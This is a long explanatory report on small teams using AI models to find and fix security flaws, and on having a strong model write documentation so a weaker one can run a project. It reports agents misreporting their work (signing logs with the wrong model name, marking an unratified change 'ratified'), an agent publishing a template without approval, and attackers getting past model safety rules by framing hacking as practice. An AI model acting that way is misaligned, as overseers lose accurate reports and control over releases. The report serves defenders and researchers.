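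Every team also has to install a growing number of fixes for other people's software. The technology site Clubic, citing VulnCheck, reported more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports more than a thousand fixes for the Linux kernel in a month. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for such a "patch wave".

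By VulnCheck's count, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which is a good reason to fix some flaws before others, but not to relax. The share has stayed about the same while the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled, so the number exploited has probably doubled too, to around 1,400. The count also leaves out weaknesses that never enter a public database, such as a password in an old commit or a flaw in a company's own program.

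The evidence favours starting with basic practice, which the NCSC says could have stopped nearly all of the attacks it has seen. The evidence against scanning at all is much weaker, because the ledger covers an outsider sending thousands of reports to volunteers, whereas a team that scans its own program can fix what it finds directly.

The team still has to limit how much it scans at once. Suppose a scan returns 60 findings and, as with curl, a little under half are real. If each finding takes an hour to check and each real one takes half a day to fix, one person would need about four weeks. If the team starts by scanning only the most exposed part of the program, it gets a list it can finish and leaves fewer known, unfixed flaws for an intruder to read about.

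### An order of work for a small team

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, puts reducing exposure and installing updates at the top of its advice. The steps below follow the same priorities and add searching for new flaws.

1. **List what is exposed.** Write down every website, API, login page, storage folder and database that answers from the internet, and who looks after it. Include old back ends for mobile apps and anything built for a supplier. The FBI found attackers searching the public logs of certificates issued to web addresses. A team can search the same logs for subdomains it has forgotten.

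2. **Remove what nobody uses.** Roth calls this "defensive minimalism", which means leaving attackers only the functions that people need for their work. A server that no longer exists needs no updates. Make a backup before deleting anything, and move administration and backup consoles off the public internet.

3. **Update dependencies.** These are the outside packages a program relies on, and the operating system and hosting software need the same attention. Start with flaws that attackers already exploit and those on a path from the internet to important data. The FBI recommends this over working down a generic severity list. If an update would break the program, CISA suggests taking the system offline or protecting it in some other way until the team can install the update.

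4. **Rotate secrets.** Issue a new key, move the programs that need it, revoke the old key and check that it no longer works. Search the whole Git history, because deleting a password from the current files leaves it in earlier commits. Where possible, use short-lived tokens limited to one task. Turn on phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key, for the hosting, code and domain accounts. If a secret has already leaked, replace it before doing anything else on this list.

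5. **Scan the code.** Ask the strongest model available to examine one exposed part at a time.

6. **Reproduce each finding.** Show on a test copy that the flaw exists.

7. **Fix the cause.** Then look for the same mistake elsewhere.

8. **Test the fix.** Check that the attack fails and that legitimate use still works.

9. **Deploy it.** Repeat the check on the live system.

Updates come before replacing most of the secrets because an intruder who is still inside an unpatched server could read the new key. Scanning comes fifth partly because the earlier steps reduce the amount of code to scan. For example, a team that has already switched off an old API doesn't need to spend a day on its flaws.

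Teams should also prepare for attacks that succeed. Zorz notes that an intruder's agents can steal data within minutes of first getting in, while Roth points out that people may need an hour to decide whether to take a production system offline. The FBI therefore recommends automatically revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems, then having people review the action. A small team could set a rule that suspends any account that suddenly requests hundreds of customer records. A false alarm would annoy one customer, and the team could restore the account with a click. Logs should go to a separate service where an intruder can't erase them.

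### One finding, from scan to release

Suppose a three-person company runs an online shop. The team lists its exposed services and finds the shop, an administration page, a forgotten test site and the back end of a discontinued mobile app. It deletes the last two, moves the administration page onto a private network, updates its packages and replaces its keys. It then gives a model a copy of the shop's code in a container with fake customer data and no production credentials.

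One of the model's findings is that the invoice download page checks whether a visitor has logged in, but not whether the invoice belongs to that visitor. The developers work on this flaw first because the page is on the internet and the invoices contain names and addresses.

To reproduce the finding, a developer creates two test customers, Ana and Ben. Logged in as Ana, the developer changes the invoice number in the web address from Ana's to Ben's, and Ben's invoice appears, which confirms the finding. If the shop had refused the request, the developer would have noted which check stopped it and closed the finding. The developer now turns the request into an automated test, which fails for now and will pass only when the shop refuses the request.

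The coding agent first proposes replacing the invoice numbers with long random codes. The codes would be harder to guess, but anyone with a link could still open the invoice from another account. The developer instead asks for the database to return an invoice only if its number matches the request and it belongs to the logged-in account. A search finds the same mistake on the delivery notes page.

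The new test passes, and Ana can still download her own invoice. But the full test suite shows that support staff can no longer open customers' invoices. The agent adds a rule for staff accounts, and the developer adds a test to check that an ordinary customer can't use it. A colleague then reads the changed lines, since a security fix can introduce a new flaw.

The team releases the fix in stages, then uses two test accounts to try Ana's request again on the live shop. Customers remain exposed while even one server runs the old version. The team also searches its logs for any account that requested long runs of invoice numbers. If it finds one, someone has probably copied customer data, and the company has to treat the case as a breach.

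### Who can use the strongest models

The shop's developer and an attacker might both ask a model to prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it, and their requests may be worded identically. Vendors therefore add safeguards to their public models that refuse or block some security requests, and they restrict their most capable models, or versions with looser safeguards, to users they have vetted. Project Glasswing began as one such restricted programme. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged it with another of its security programmes in October 2026, creating three tiers of access. Open-source projects can also sign up for Anthropic's scanning service, which gives them free scans by its strongest models, so their maintainers don't need access to the models themselves.

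A small company with private code may not qualify for any of these. It can still do a lot with a public model by asking for defensive work. For example, a developer can ask for a test showing that one customer can't read another's invoice. The test gives the company what it needs, and a safeguard is less likely to block this request than one for a working attack. If the model refuses part of a scan, the developer should record which files it skipped and check them by another method, so that no one mistakes an incomplete scan for a clean one.

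Attackers also have ways around these restrictions. In the campaign that Italy observed, built-in instructions to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises bypassed the model's safety rules. The NCSC says attackers also use cheap open models and illegally resold access. Running the frameworks still takes some skill, and Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums are asking for tutors. Gray is watching for pay-per-use services that would remove the need for that skill.

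Restricting access to top models probably does most to delay attacks that need one, such as those that depend on finding a subtle new flaw. It does much less to stop attackers from finding a forgotten key, because a weaker model can find it just as well. Defenders can also complete the first four steps of the list without a restricted model.

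## Writing documentation while the strongest model is available

A project can lose access to the model that built it while its servers, data and backups stay intact. It then loses everything that model could work out for itself but nobody had written down, such as which error messages are wrong. One remedy is to have the strongest available model write this knowledge down in advance, then check that a weaker model can run the project from the documents alone.

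### How Gene Kim lost Fable 5 and recovered

The case for this practice rests largely on Gene Kim's experience in June 2026, which O'Reilly reports. Kim had built a searchable personal archive of 25,923 screenshots, 13,651 YouTube videos and 590 recorded meetings. It spanned about 50 repositories and 50,000 lines of code, and was run by several long-running agents, each with its own name and job.

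Kim finished the system with Fable 5 but can't have built all of it with the model unless Kim had early access. Most of the code took two months to write, and GitHub (2026) announced Fable for its Copilot assistant on 9 June, only three days before the shutdown. A project can evidently come to depend on a new model within days.

The first warning came when Fable declined a task over YouTube's terms of service and the session switched to Opus 4.8, which couldn't operate the tools Fable had built. Then, on 11 June, the programmer Steve Yegge told Kim that Fable would become unavailable in ten days. The deadline was probably 22 June, when Anthropic planned to remove Fable from its subscriptions and charge for it based on usage, according to *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*.

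Kim planned to spend the ten days having Fable update all the documentation and write answer keys, which are tasks with known correct results. A new Opus session would then attempt the tasks using only the repositories and the documents. Kim compared this to Netflix's practice of deliberately breaking parts of its own infrastructure to check that the rest keeps working.

About a day into the plan, the US government's order ended access to Fable, and Kim's two most important agents dropped to Opus 4.8 mid-conversation. Almost none of the problems that followed produced an error. For example, the main command-line tool had an outdated help message that listed a working command as nonexistent. Fable had checked the source code, concluded that the message was wrong and run the command, but Opus relied on the message and stopped.

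One agent signed its log entries "bridge (Fable)" all day while running on Opus. A change reached the main branch marked "ratified" although nobody had ratified it. An agent also made a confident claim about a software dependency, which was disproved by listing the contents of one folder. Kim shut down twelve timers on two agents, along with the system's own task scheduler, but a job scheduled through Claude Code still ran at three in the morning, and the dashboard stayed green.

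Better documentation would have prevented only some of this. A corrected help message would have let Opus continue, and a complete list of scheduled jobs would have shown Kim what else to stop. The wrong model name in the log and the false "ratified" mark require software changes. The harness should log the model's name so the agent doesn't have to report it, and changes should not reach the main branch until a person has approved them.

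Kim recovered within a few hours because Fable had already written most of the missing documentation. Fable had never committed the drafts to a repository, but Kim and Opus found them about 80% finished and used them to rebuild the documents. Two new Opus sessions, given only those documents, then stabilised the system. The recovery was partly luck, because an agent working in a temporary container could have lost the drafts when the container closed.

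Nobody knows how Opus would have managed without the drafts, and *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) points out that controlled studies of whether context files help have given mixed results. But committing unfinished documents takes almost no effort, and Kim's recovery depended on finding some.

### What to have the model write

Kim has since studied 22,000 of his own agent conversations. In his experience, work goes best when a large model plans, decides and checks the output, and a small model only carries out the plan. When the small model owns the task and asks the large one for advice, details get lost. Good documentation preserves some of the large model's planning for when that model is unavailable.

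The context file should be short, because the agent reads it in every session. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) recommends a brief description of the project, then mostly known traps, with longer instructions in separate files that the agent opens when it needs them. A known trap is something a sensible newcomer would get wrong, such as a folder called "old_import" that the live service still uses. This advice is for Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic says older ones needed firmer rules, so a file for Opus 4.8 may have to spell out more than one for Fable.

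Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, Codex for AGENTS.md, and Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md. A team that might switch harnesses should keep a copy of the file, or a pointer to the main one, under each name.

Wrong help text needs correcting in the program itself. A note in the context file to ignore the help text would leave the agent with two conflicting statements, and a weaker model may follow the wrong one.

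Runbooks are written steps for operating or repairing a system. Each should include when to use it, which commands to run, what a correct result looks like, and when to stop and ask a person. *Use Fable Before You Know What to Ask* (Every, 2026) gives an example from outside programming. Becky Isjwara, head of social media at the media company Every, had spent weeks trying to get Opus 4.8 to turn livestreams into short clips, but the model cut off words and let the captions drift out of sync. She gave Fable the same job and the failed attempts, and asked for a method a cheaper model could follow. Fable matched the first and last words of each segment to exact timestamps, then inspected frames of the finished clip.

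Every advises writing scripts for the steps that follow fixed rules and guidance with examples for the judgement calls, then asking Fable to list whatever still needs Fable. The scripts are probably more dependable than the guidance, because a script runs the same way whichever model starts it. When the article appeared, Isjwara had not yet tried the method with Opus on a new video.

Documentation should record the reasons for design decisions so that a weaker model doesn't remove something that looks unnecessary. For example, if a program saves a record of each payment before sending it, an agent tidying the code might move that step to the end, and customers could then be charged twice after a crash. A note on each decision should explain the problem, the alternatives the developers rejected and what would justify a change. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that asking Fable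 to reproduce its internal reasoning can trigger a refusal and pass the request to Opus 4.8. Asking for the constraints and rejected alternatives is safer and more useful to the next reader.

An answer key lets a team test whether the other documents work. Each task in the test should have a result that a program or a person can verify, such as a count, the contents of a file or the state of a service. The expected result should come from running the system while it works properly. If the model writes the result without running the system, the same mistake can appear in both the documents and the key, and the test will pass anyway. The team should keep the key outside the repository, where the agent taking the test can't read it.

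Session logs record what finished documents leave out, including failed attempts and the exact commands that worked. Some harnesses save them automatically, including OpenClaw, which stores a transcript file for every session. One user exported the Fable session before handing a website project to Opus, according to *Fable 5 to Opus 4.8*, a post on the course site Skool. Anthropic suggests having Fable review past sessions and save each lesson in its own file, with a one-line summary at the top and an explanation of why it mattered.

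Old logs record what was true when they were written, which may have changed since. In an experiment in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a coding agent maintaining a shop's software read that orders of at least 100 qualified for free shipping. The threshold in the settings file then dropped to 50, but the agent still answered that an order of 60 didn't qualify, because the old figure remained in its conversation. Logs can also contain passwords, so teams need to search them for secrets and restrict access to them.

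### Running a cold-start test

A cold-start test gives a fresh model session only the repository and its documents, then compares its work with the answer key. The test needs care because knowledge can reach the session in other ways.

1. **Make a new copy.** Clone the repository from its remote server into a container with test data and no production credentials. Don't copy the developer's own folder, which may contain documents that nobody has committed. A fresh clone would have revealed that Fable's drafts were missing.

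2. **Remove other sources of memory.** Claude Code now saves memories from earlier sessions automatically. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, switched this off for their experiment and gave each agent a separate settings folder.

3. **Record the setup.** Note the model version, the harness release and the settings. Take the model's name from the harness or the vendor's response, since an agent can be wrong about which model it is running on.

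4. **Ask for an assessment first.** Before the agent changes anything, have it state what is finished, what is in progress and what comes next. When the Skool user gave Opus the project's planning files, it noticed that a status line was probably out of date and recommended trusting the code repository's history instead.

5. **Set the tasks.** Use a new session for each one and give no hints. If the agent asks a question that the documents should answer, record it as a fault in the documents.

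6. **Check the results.** Look at the files, the database and the scheduler, not only at the agent's closing message.

7. **Correct and repeat.** Work out whether each failure came from a missing document, a false one, one the agent ignored, or a task beyond the model. Fix the cause, commit the change and run the whole test again with new details.

### An example with appointment reminders

Suppose a veterinary practice has a small service that texts pet owners the evening before an appointment. At 6 p.m., a job reads the next day's appointments from a database and sends the messages through an outside company. Staff can preview or resend messages with a command-line tool. The developer built the service with the strongest model and wants to know whether a cheaper one could run it.

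In an afternoon, the strong model writes a one-page context file, three runbooks (for pausing the job, resending messages and restoring the database), a page of design decisions and new help text for the tool. With the developer's help, it also writes six tasks. The developer runs each task in three new sessions with the weaker model. The first three tasks can't affect customers, so each needs only two passes, but the last three could, so each must pass in all three sessions.

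| Task | Correct result | First test | Fault found | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run all the tests | 142 tests run and pass | 0 of 3 | The context file names an old test folder | 3 of 3 |
| Preview tomorrow's messages | 17 messages, none to owners who opted out | 3 of 3 | None | 3 of 3 |
| Fix a planted date bug | A hidden test passes and nothing else breaks | 2 of 3 | No warning that another program overwrites one of the files | 3 of 3 |
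| Pause the evening job | No reminder job can start | 0 of 3 | The runbook omits a second schedule in the harness | 3 of 3 |
| Resend after a partial failure | Only the six failed messages go out | 1 of 3 | The help text leaves out the option for failed messages | 3 of 3 |
| Publish a new message template | The agent stops because nobody has approved it | 2 of 3 | No document says what counts as approval | 2 of 3 |

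The strong model had copied the line with the old test folder from the README without running the command. The developer corrects that line, adds the missing warning, lists both schedules in the runbook and repairs the help text. The developer also adds a line to the context file stating that a template counts as approved only when the practice manager has signed off on it in the code review.

For the second test, the developer changes the appointments, the failed messages and the planted bug so that the agent can't pass by finding the old answers in the corrected documents. The weaker model now passes 17 of 18 sessions, up from eight. In the remaining session, the agent publishes a template without approval. This failure is serious despite the high overall score, because one unapproved message could reach every customer.

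The developer revokes the agent's credential for publishing templates instead of writing a third version of the rule. From then on, the agent prepares the change and a person publishes it.

Three passes are also weak evidence, because a task that fails one time in five will pass three sessions in a row about half the time. The developer therefore runs the resend task 14 times, since a task with that failure rate has only about a 4% chance of passing all 14.

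### The price of the documents

A team could spend a lot of money and time on documents that nobody needs. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. At roughly ten tokens a line, reading Kim's 50,000 lines once would cost about $5, and writing 40,000 tokens of documentation would cost $2. The actual cost would be several times higher because the harness resends the conversation on every pass. Verses Over Variables' *What to Build with Claude's Fable before the meter starts* estimates a few dollars for a heavy document job and sometimes more than ten.

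People's time costs more, because those 40,000 tokens are about 30,000 words, which take around two hours to read and far longer to check. A team can save much of this time by running the cold-start test before writing anything, then documenting only what the weaker model gets wrong. In the veterinary example, the weaker model might have completed the preview task without any new documents.

Some projects, such as a hobby project, can wait for the model to return instead. Fable was available again by early July, and Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic restored it to its more expensive subscriptions from 20 July. But nobody knew in June how long the suspension would last, so the documents are most useful for work that can't stop, such as the evening reminders.

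### False statements in confident prose

A strong model can write documentation that reads well but is wrong, and a weaker model is less likely than a strong one to notice the errors. Checking each claim against the code or a command's output can catch them. Anthropic recommends telling Fable to compare every claim in a progress report with a tool result from the same session, and says this nearly eliminated invented status reports in its tests. The same instruction suits documentation, though Anthropic tested it only on progress reports. Anthropic also finds that a separate session with no memory of the work tends to check it better than the model that did it.

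Ordinary programs can check some claims more cheaply. The system in *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) compares the file paths, script names and software versions in a document with the current repository. A passage passes if every claim the system could check is correct, so it may still contain other false claims.

Those other kinds deserve more of a reviewer's time. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about file locations in the context files of 3,346 open-source projects and estimate that only 2.2% were wrong. But 33 of 184 rules (18%) about which parts of a program could use which others were already broken on the day someone wrote them. Many of these rules described the design a team wanted instead of the one it had. A documented rule such as "the website never imports server code" should become an automated test, which will show at once whether the code follows it.

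A language model can check prose that fixed rules can't. In *Remember Your Trace* (2026), an automatic checker of generated documentation agreed with human reviewers on 47 of 50 documents. The system excludes documents that fail the check from the references it uses to check others, which keeps one error from spreading.

Reasons for decisions are the hardest part to verify, because code shows what a developer did but rarely why. The documentation should cite a source for each reason, such as a commit, a saved session or a person, and label any reason the model inferred from the code as an inference.

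### Documents that fall behind the code

Correct documents go out of date when the code changes, and agents tend to follow them anyway. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the context file specified one coding convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

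One added sentence, telling the agents to follow the existing code when it differed from the documentation, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. In these projects the code was always right. In a project where the code violates design rules, as in the cases Ghimire and Damian found, the same sentence could lead an agent to copy the violations. The instruction should apply to descriptions of the code, not to prohibitions.

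Outdated commands do subtler harm. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, ran 732 bug-fixing sessions on three real projects. One project had moved its tests to a new folder, but its context file still gave a command with the old path, which agents used in 78 of 80 sessions. The command ran no tests, but the harness recorded a success because of how the agents shortened the output. Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its fix with one of these empty test runs in 19 of 40 sessions. The agents still fixed nearly every bug, so a team that looked only at the results would not have noticed the problem. No agent repaired a context file in any session.

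A runbook should therefore state roughly how many tests ought to run. Correcting an outdated line is also better than deleting it. In another of the projects, agents went to an old folder in 20 of 80 sessions when the researchers had deleted the line that named it, and in none when they had corrected the line.

Keeping the documents in the same repository as the code makes corrections easier to manage, because a developer can change both in one commit and a reviewer can see if only one has changed. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that checks recent commits against a list of which document covers which files. At the start of a session, it warns the agent if the code has changed but its document hasn't. The project needed the script because outdated documents had misled its agents at least twice. In one case, an agent connected a game's damage calculations to a system that the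 developers had already replaced.

Jarmak recommends giving every document an owner, a reason to exist, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. Changes should be small, because false statements are hard to spot when a model rewrites the whole file.

The developer should run the full cold-start test after any change to the model, the harness or the way the service runs. After a smaller change, repeating the affected tasks is enough. For example, if the veterinary practice switches to another text-message company, the developer should repeat the preview and resend tasks but can skip the date-bug task.

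Documents can also become unsuitable when the model changes, even if the code doesn't. Anthropic warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a successor arrived in November, so a much stronger model may already be reading a manual written for Opus 4.8 in June. Keeping the detailed steps for weaker models in separate files lets a team leave them out when a stronger model takes over.

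## Whether a strong model's documents let a weaker one take over

Gene Kim's recovery is a single case without a comparison, so it doesn't show how much the documents contributed. Several research groups ran such comparisons in 2026, and their results look contradictory. A weaker model does much better when given a stronger model's working record, but the context files that models write for a repository barely help.

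### Inheriting a stronger model's record

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the model behind an agent partway through a series of online shopping, trip planning or web search tasks, in which each task depended on earlier ones. The new model took over about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and received the old model's full record of reasoning, actions and results. The researchers compared the new model's score on the remaining tasks with its score when it had handled the whole series itself.

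Weaker models generally improved after inheriting a stronger model's history. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, gained about 35 percentage points from the history of the 27-billion-parameter version. Part of the gain came from better earlier results, such as correct purchases. But a smaller gain remained when the researchers compared only runs in which both histories contained the same successes and failures on earlier tasks.

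The record also seems to work as a set of examples. When given the larger model's history instead of its own, the small model wrote more detailed product searches, and it mentioned the budget and checked its work more often. In one case, it bought the right item after buying the wrong one with its own history. Choi and colleagues call this behaviour transfer, though they have not shown that it caused the higher scores.

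They then shortened the record in two ways. One version left out the reasoning but kept the actions, results and answers. The other replaced each earlier task with a summary by the 27B model. The small model's mean score across the three kinds of task was 28.6 with the full history, 14.7 with summaries and 12.5 without the reasoning. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the predecessor, the scores were 28.2, 16.9 and 15.1. The small model scored roughly half as well with the shorter versions, even though a strong model wrote the summaries, which is a good argument for keeping full records.

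Users of hosted models can't keep a record that full, because the major closed models don't reveal their raw reasoning through their standard APIs. A saved Fable session is therefore closer to the version that scored 12.5. Written reasons for decisions might replace some of the missing reasoning, but Choi and colleagues did not test that.

Switching from a weak model to a strong one usually hurts performance, possibly because the strong model picks up the weak one's habits. After inheriting the small model's shopping history, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the small model did. Its mean score was 23.7 with the full history and 29.9 with summaries, both below its score alone. Summaries help in this direction, perhaps because they keep the facts and drop most of the bad examples.

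A project that gets its strong model back after a month on a weaker one should therefore summarise that month's sessions and keep the strong model's sessions in full. When models alternated several times, this rule beat passing on everything in all 16 comparisons. In one set of shopping tasks, it raised the score from 23.5 to 32.3. The rule works only if the logs correctly name the model behind each session, and Kim's logs did not.

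### The same swap in code

Results from shopping and travel tasks are weak evidence about coding. A coding agent can reread the files, run the tests and look through the Git history, so it depends less on its predecessor's account. Few teams would choose a 4-billion-parameter model as their fallback, which also limits how far the results apply.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar swap on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests that check each fix. A stronger model started the work and a cheaper one from the same vendor finished it. The table shows their results beside those of Choi and colleagues.

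| What the weaker model inherits | Qwen3.5-27B to 4B, mean score outside code | Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5, issues solved | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna, issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 28.6 | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Summary by the stronger model | 14.7 | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Record without reasoning | 12.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Edited files only | Not tested | 60.9% | 75.4% |

Working alone on the same issues, Haiku solved 54.6% and Luna 63.6%, so even the half-finished files helped. In code, a summary did about as well as the full record, probably because the repository already contained most of what a summary leaves out. Without any record, the cheaper models needed 1.6 to 2 times as many steps after the switch as they did with a summary. With every form of record, they still solved fewer issues than Opus and Sol did alone (75.8% and 85.8%).

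A record left by the first agent may do more to save effort than to raise the success rate. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted agents at 181 points in 75 of the longer SWE-bench tasks and gave the unfinished work to another model. Compared with the files alone, a log or notes cut the successor's median number of logged actions and results by 20% to 59%. A full log raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points, and notes raised it by 1 to 11 points, which in several cases could be chance. The records helped most when the first agent had already seen a test fail and tried a repair, because the files alone don't show what it had tried.

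The study's models were of similar size, so it doesn't directly test a move from a strong model to a weaker one, but it does suggest what a handover note should contain. Its structured version lists the changed files, the last test command, what the evidence showed, what remains uncertain, what to check and what might need undoing. The harness can fill in several of these fields from its logs instead of relying on the model's memory.

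In both coding studies, the successor immediately continued the same repair. Kim's Opus sessions instead had to run a large system, including parts that nobody had worked on that day.

### What notes leave out

Longer-lived notes have a different weakness, which Goyal and Ray (2026) measured in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They created 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, using random codes as answers so that a model couldn't guess them. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each condensed the histories into notes, then answered the questions from their own notes and from the other model's.

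| Reader | Full history | Its own notes | The other model's notes | Fixed fields filled in by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 71% | 38% | 48% | 84% |
| Qwen | 91% | 47% | 34% | 99% |

Changing the writer produced a gain of 9.9 points in one direction and a loss of 13.3 points in the other, which nearly cancel when averaged. Qwen wrote better notes. In a preliminary test, its notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence, while Llama's longer notes kept 64.5%. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the notes' shortfall to the writing stage, and rewriting the notes in the reader's own style did not help in a partial test. These results support having the strongest available model write the documents, and suggest that reviewers should check for missing facts before wording.

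The fixed fields did much better because the writer only had to fill in values such as a project's deadline. The comparison overstates this format's advantage, because the researchers had designed the fields around the events in their histories, and the reader looked up individual records instead of reading one long text. Still, the format suits some project knowledge. For example, it is harder to leave something out of a list of every scheduled job, with its command, its schedule and the way to stop it, than out of a paragraph about scheduling.

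Nobody can recover a fact from notes that omit it. When the new model rewrote inherited notes without the original history, it never reached 90% of the accuracy that its own notes would have given. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it ran out of output space each time. The history is therefore worth keeping even when the notes look complete, but a team should check that its fallback model can process it.

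Search makes a large archive easier to use, but it can fail without showing an error. A simple search system found the right passage only about 60% of the time. Upgrading the model that indexes the text improved accuracy by 11.9 points when the researchers reindexed everything, but by only 5.0 points when they reindexed half. The half-reindexed archive still returned results, so a user would have had no obvious sign of a problem.

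Both models were small and old, and the histories were synthetic. Stronger models should lose less when writing the documents, but they will also have much longer histories to condense.

### Context files that repeat the repository

The results for context files are much less encouraging. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents the same tasks with no context file, with one that a model had written using the harness's standard command, and, where one existed, with the developers' own file. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 less-known projects. These are the shares of tasks solved in the less-known projects:

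| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Human-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, model-written files lowered success by 2 points in these projects and by half a point in the popular ones, differences small enough to be chance. They raised costs by 23% and 20%, respectively. Human-written files raised success by 2.4 points, which could also be chance, and costs by up to 19%. They beat the model-written files by about 4 points, which is less likely to be chance. The weakest model gained most from the human-written files, and the strongest lost a little. That pattern would help a fallback plan, but each model's figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so a larger test is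 needed to check it.

Gloaguen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 write files for the two weaker models. These files improved results by about 2% on the popular projects and worsened them by about 3% on the others, compared with the files the weaker models wrote for themselves. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the advice to have the strong model write for the weak one, and the results showed no consistent benefit.

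The agents did follow the files. For example, they used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. But descriptions of the repository's layout did not help them find the relevant files sooner. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, the model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the human-written ones. The files contained useful information, but most of it was already in the README.

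Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, also found that descriptions helped a weak model when they stated rules missing from the code. In one of their small test programs, the code checked access rules in the order it received them. The developers intended it to follow the rules' priorities, with a refusal winning any tie, but only the description stated this. A weak model asked to implement the intended behaviour failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. The result was the same for two other programs whose code did not state the intended rules. A description of a 423-line file whose logic was plain from the code made no difference.

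Their larger test covered ten real repositories and two families of models. When they hid the source file from the agent, a good description raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the agent could read the source, as it normally can, the description didn't help.

### Instructions for particular jobs

A procedure may be harder to rediscover than a repository's layout. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens for a particular kind of job, much like runbooks. It covers 87 tasks in eight fields, run on 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills that people had written and reviewed raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The rise for the 16 software engineering tasks was smaller, from 37.6% to 49.2%. MiniMax M2.7, a weaker model, did slightly better with skills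 (34.9%) than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them (32.7%).

Agents did worse when they had to write their own skills first than when they had no skills. Scores fell by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent their effort on writing instead of solving the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but stated confidently. The loss was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, cited by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up.

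This is weaker evidence against Kim's practice than it looks. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills after seeing a task and used them immediately. They had no experience of the job, whereas a model that has run a system for weeks may have learned which help messages are wrong and which jobs keep restarting.

Testing and revision also make a large difference, because a model can evidently write good instructions but its first draft is unreliable. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that optimises skills automatically. On the same benchmark, agents succeeded on 60.7% of tasks with its skills, 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills they had written themselves.

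Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, revised instructions for a weaker model. They suspected that strong models add steps the instructions leave out, such as inspecting a file first or checking the result, and that weak models skip them. They run both models on the same tasks with the same instructions, and another model labels each step by its role, such as preparation, action, check or recovery. A program then lines up the two sequences and totals the differences, counting 1 for an unmatched step and 0.5 for a step with the same role but a different technique. Dividing the total by the combined number of steps in both runs gives a distance from 0 (identical) to 1. In one example, two five-step runs differed by 4 points, so the distance was 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4.

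The distance shows only that the procedures differ. To repair the skill, a model looks for steps that the weak agent omitted, did badly or did in the wrong order, and edits the instructions to fix them. If a change doesn't reduce the failures, the model has to try something stronger than clearer advice, such as a required check. After several rounds, the method keeps the version that does best on separate validation tasks. Lan and colleagues report significantly higher success for weak agents on three benchmarks. The revised skill also helped the strong agent, so extra detail for a weak agent doesn't necessarily hurt a strong one. Anthropic's warning about overly prescriptive instructions for Fable suggests that such detail can sometimes do harm.

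A team can use a simple version of this method during the cold-start test. While it still has both models, it can run each on the same runbook and compare the logs. If the strong model checks the number of recipients before sending messages and the weak one doesn't, the runbook needs that check as a written step.

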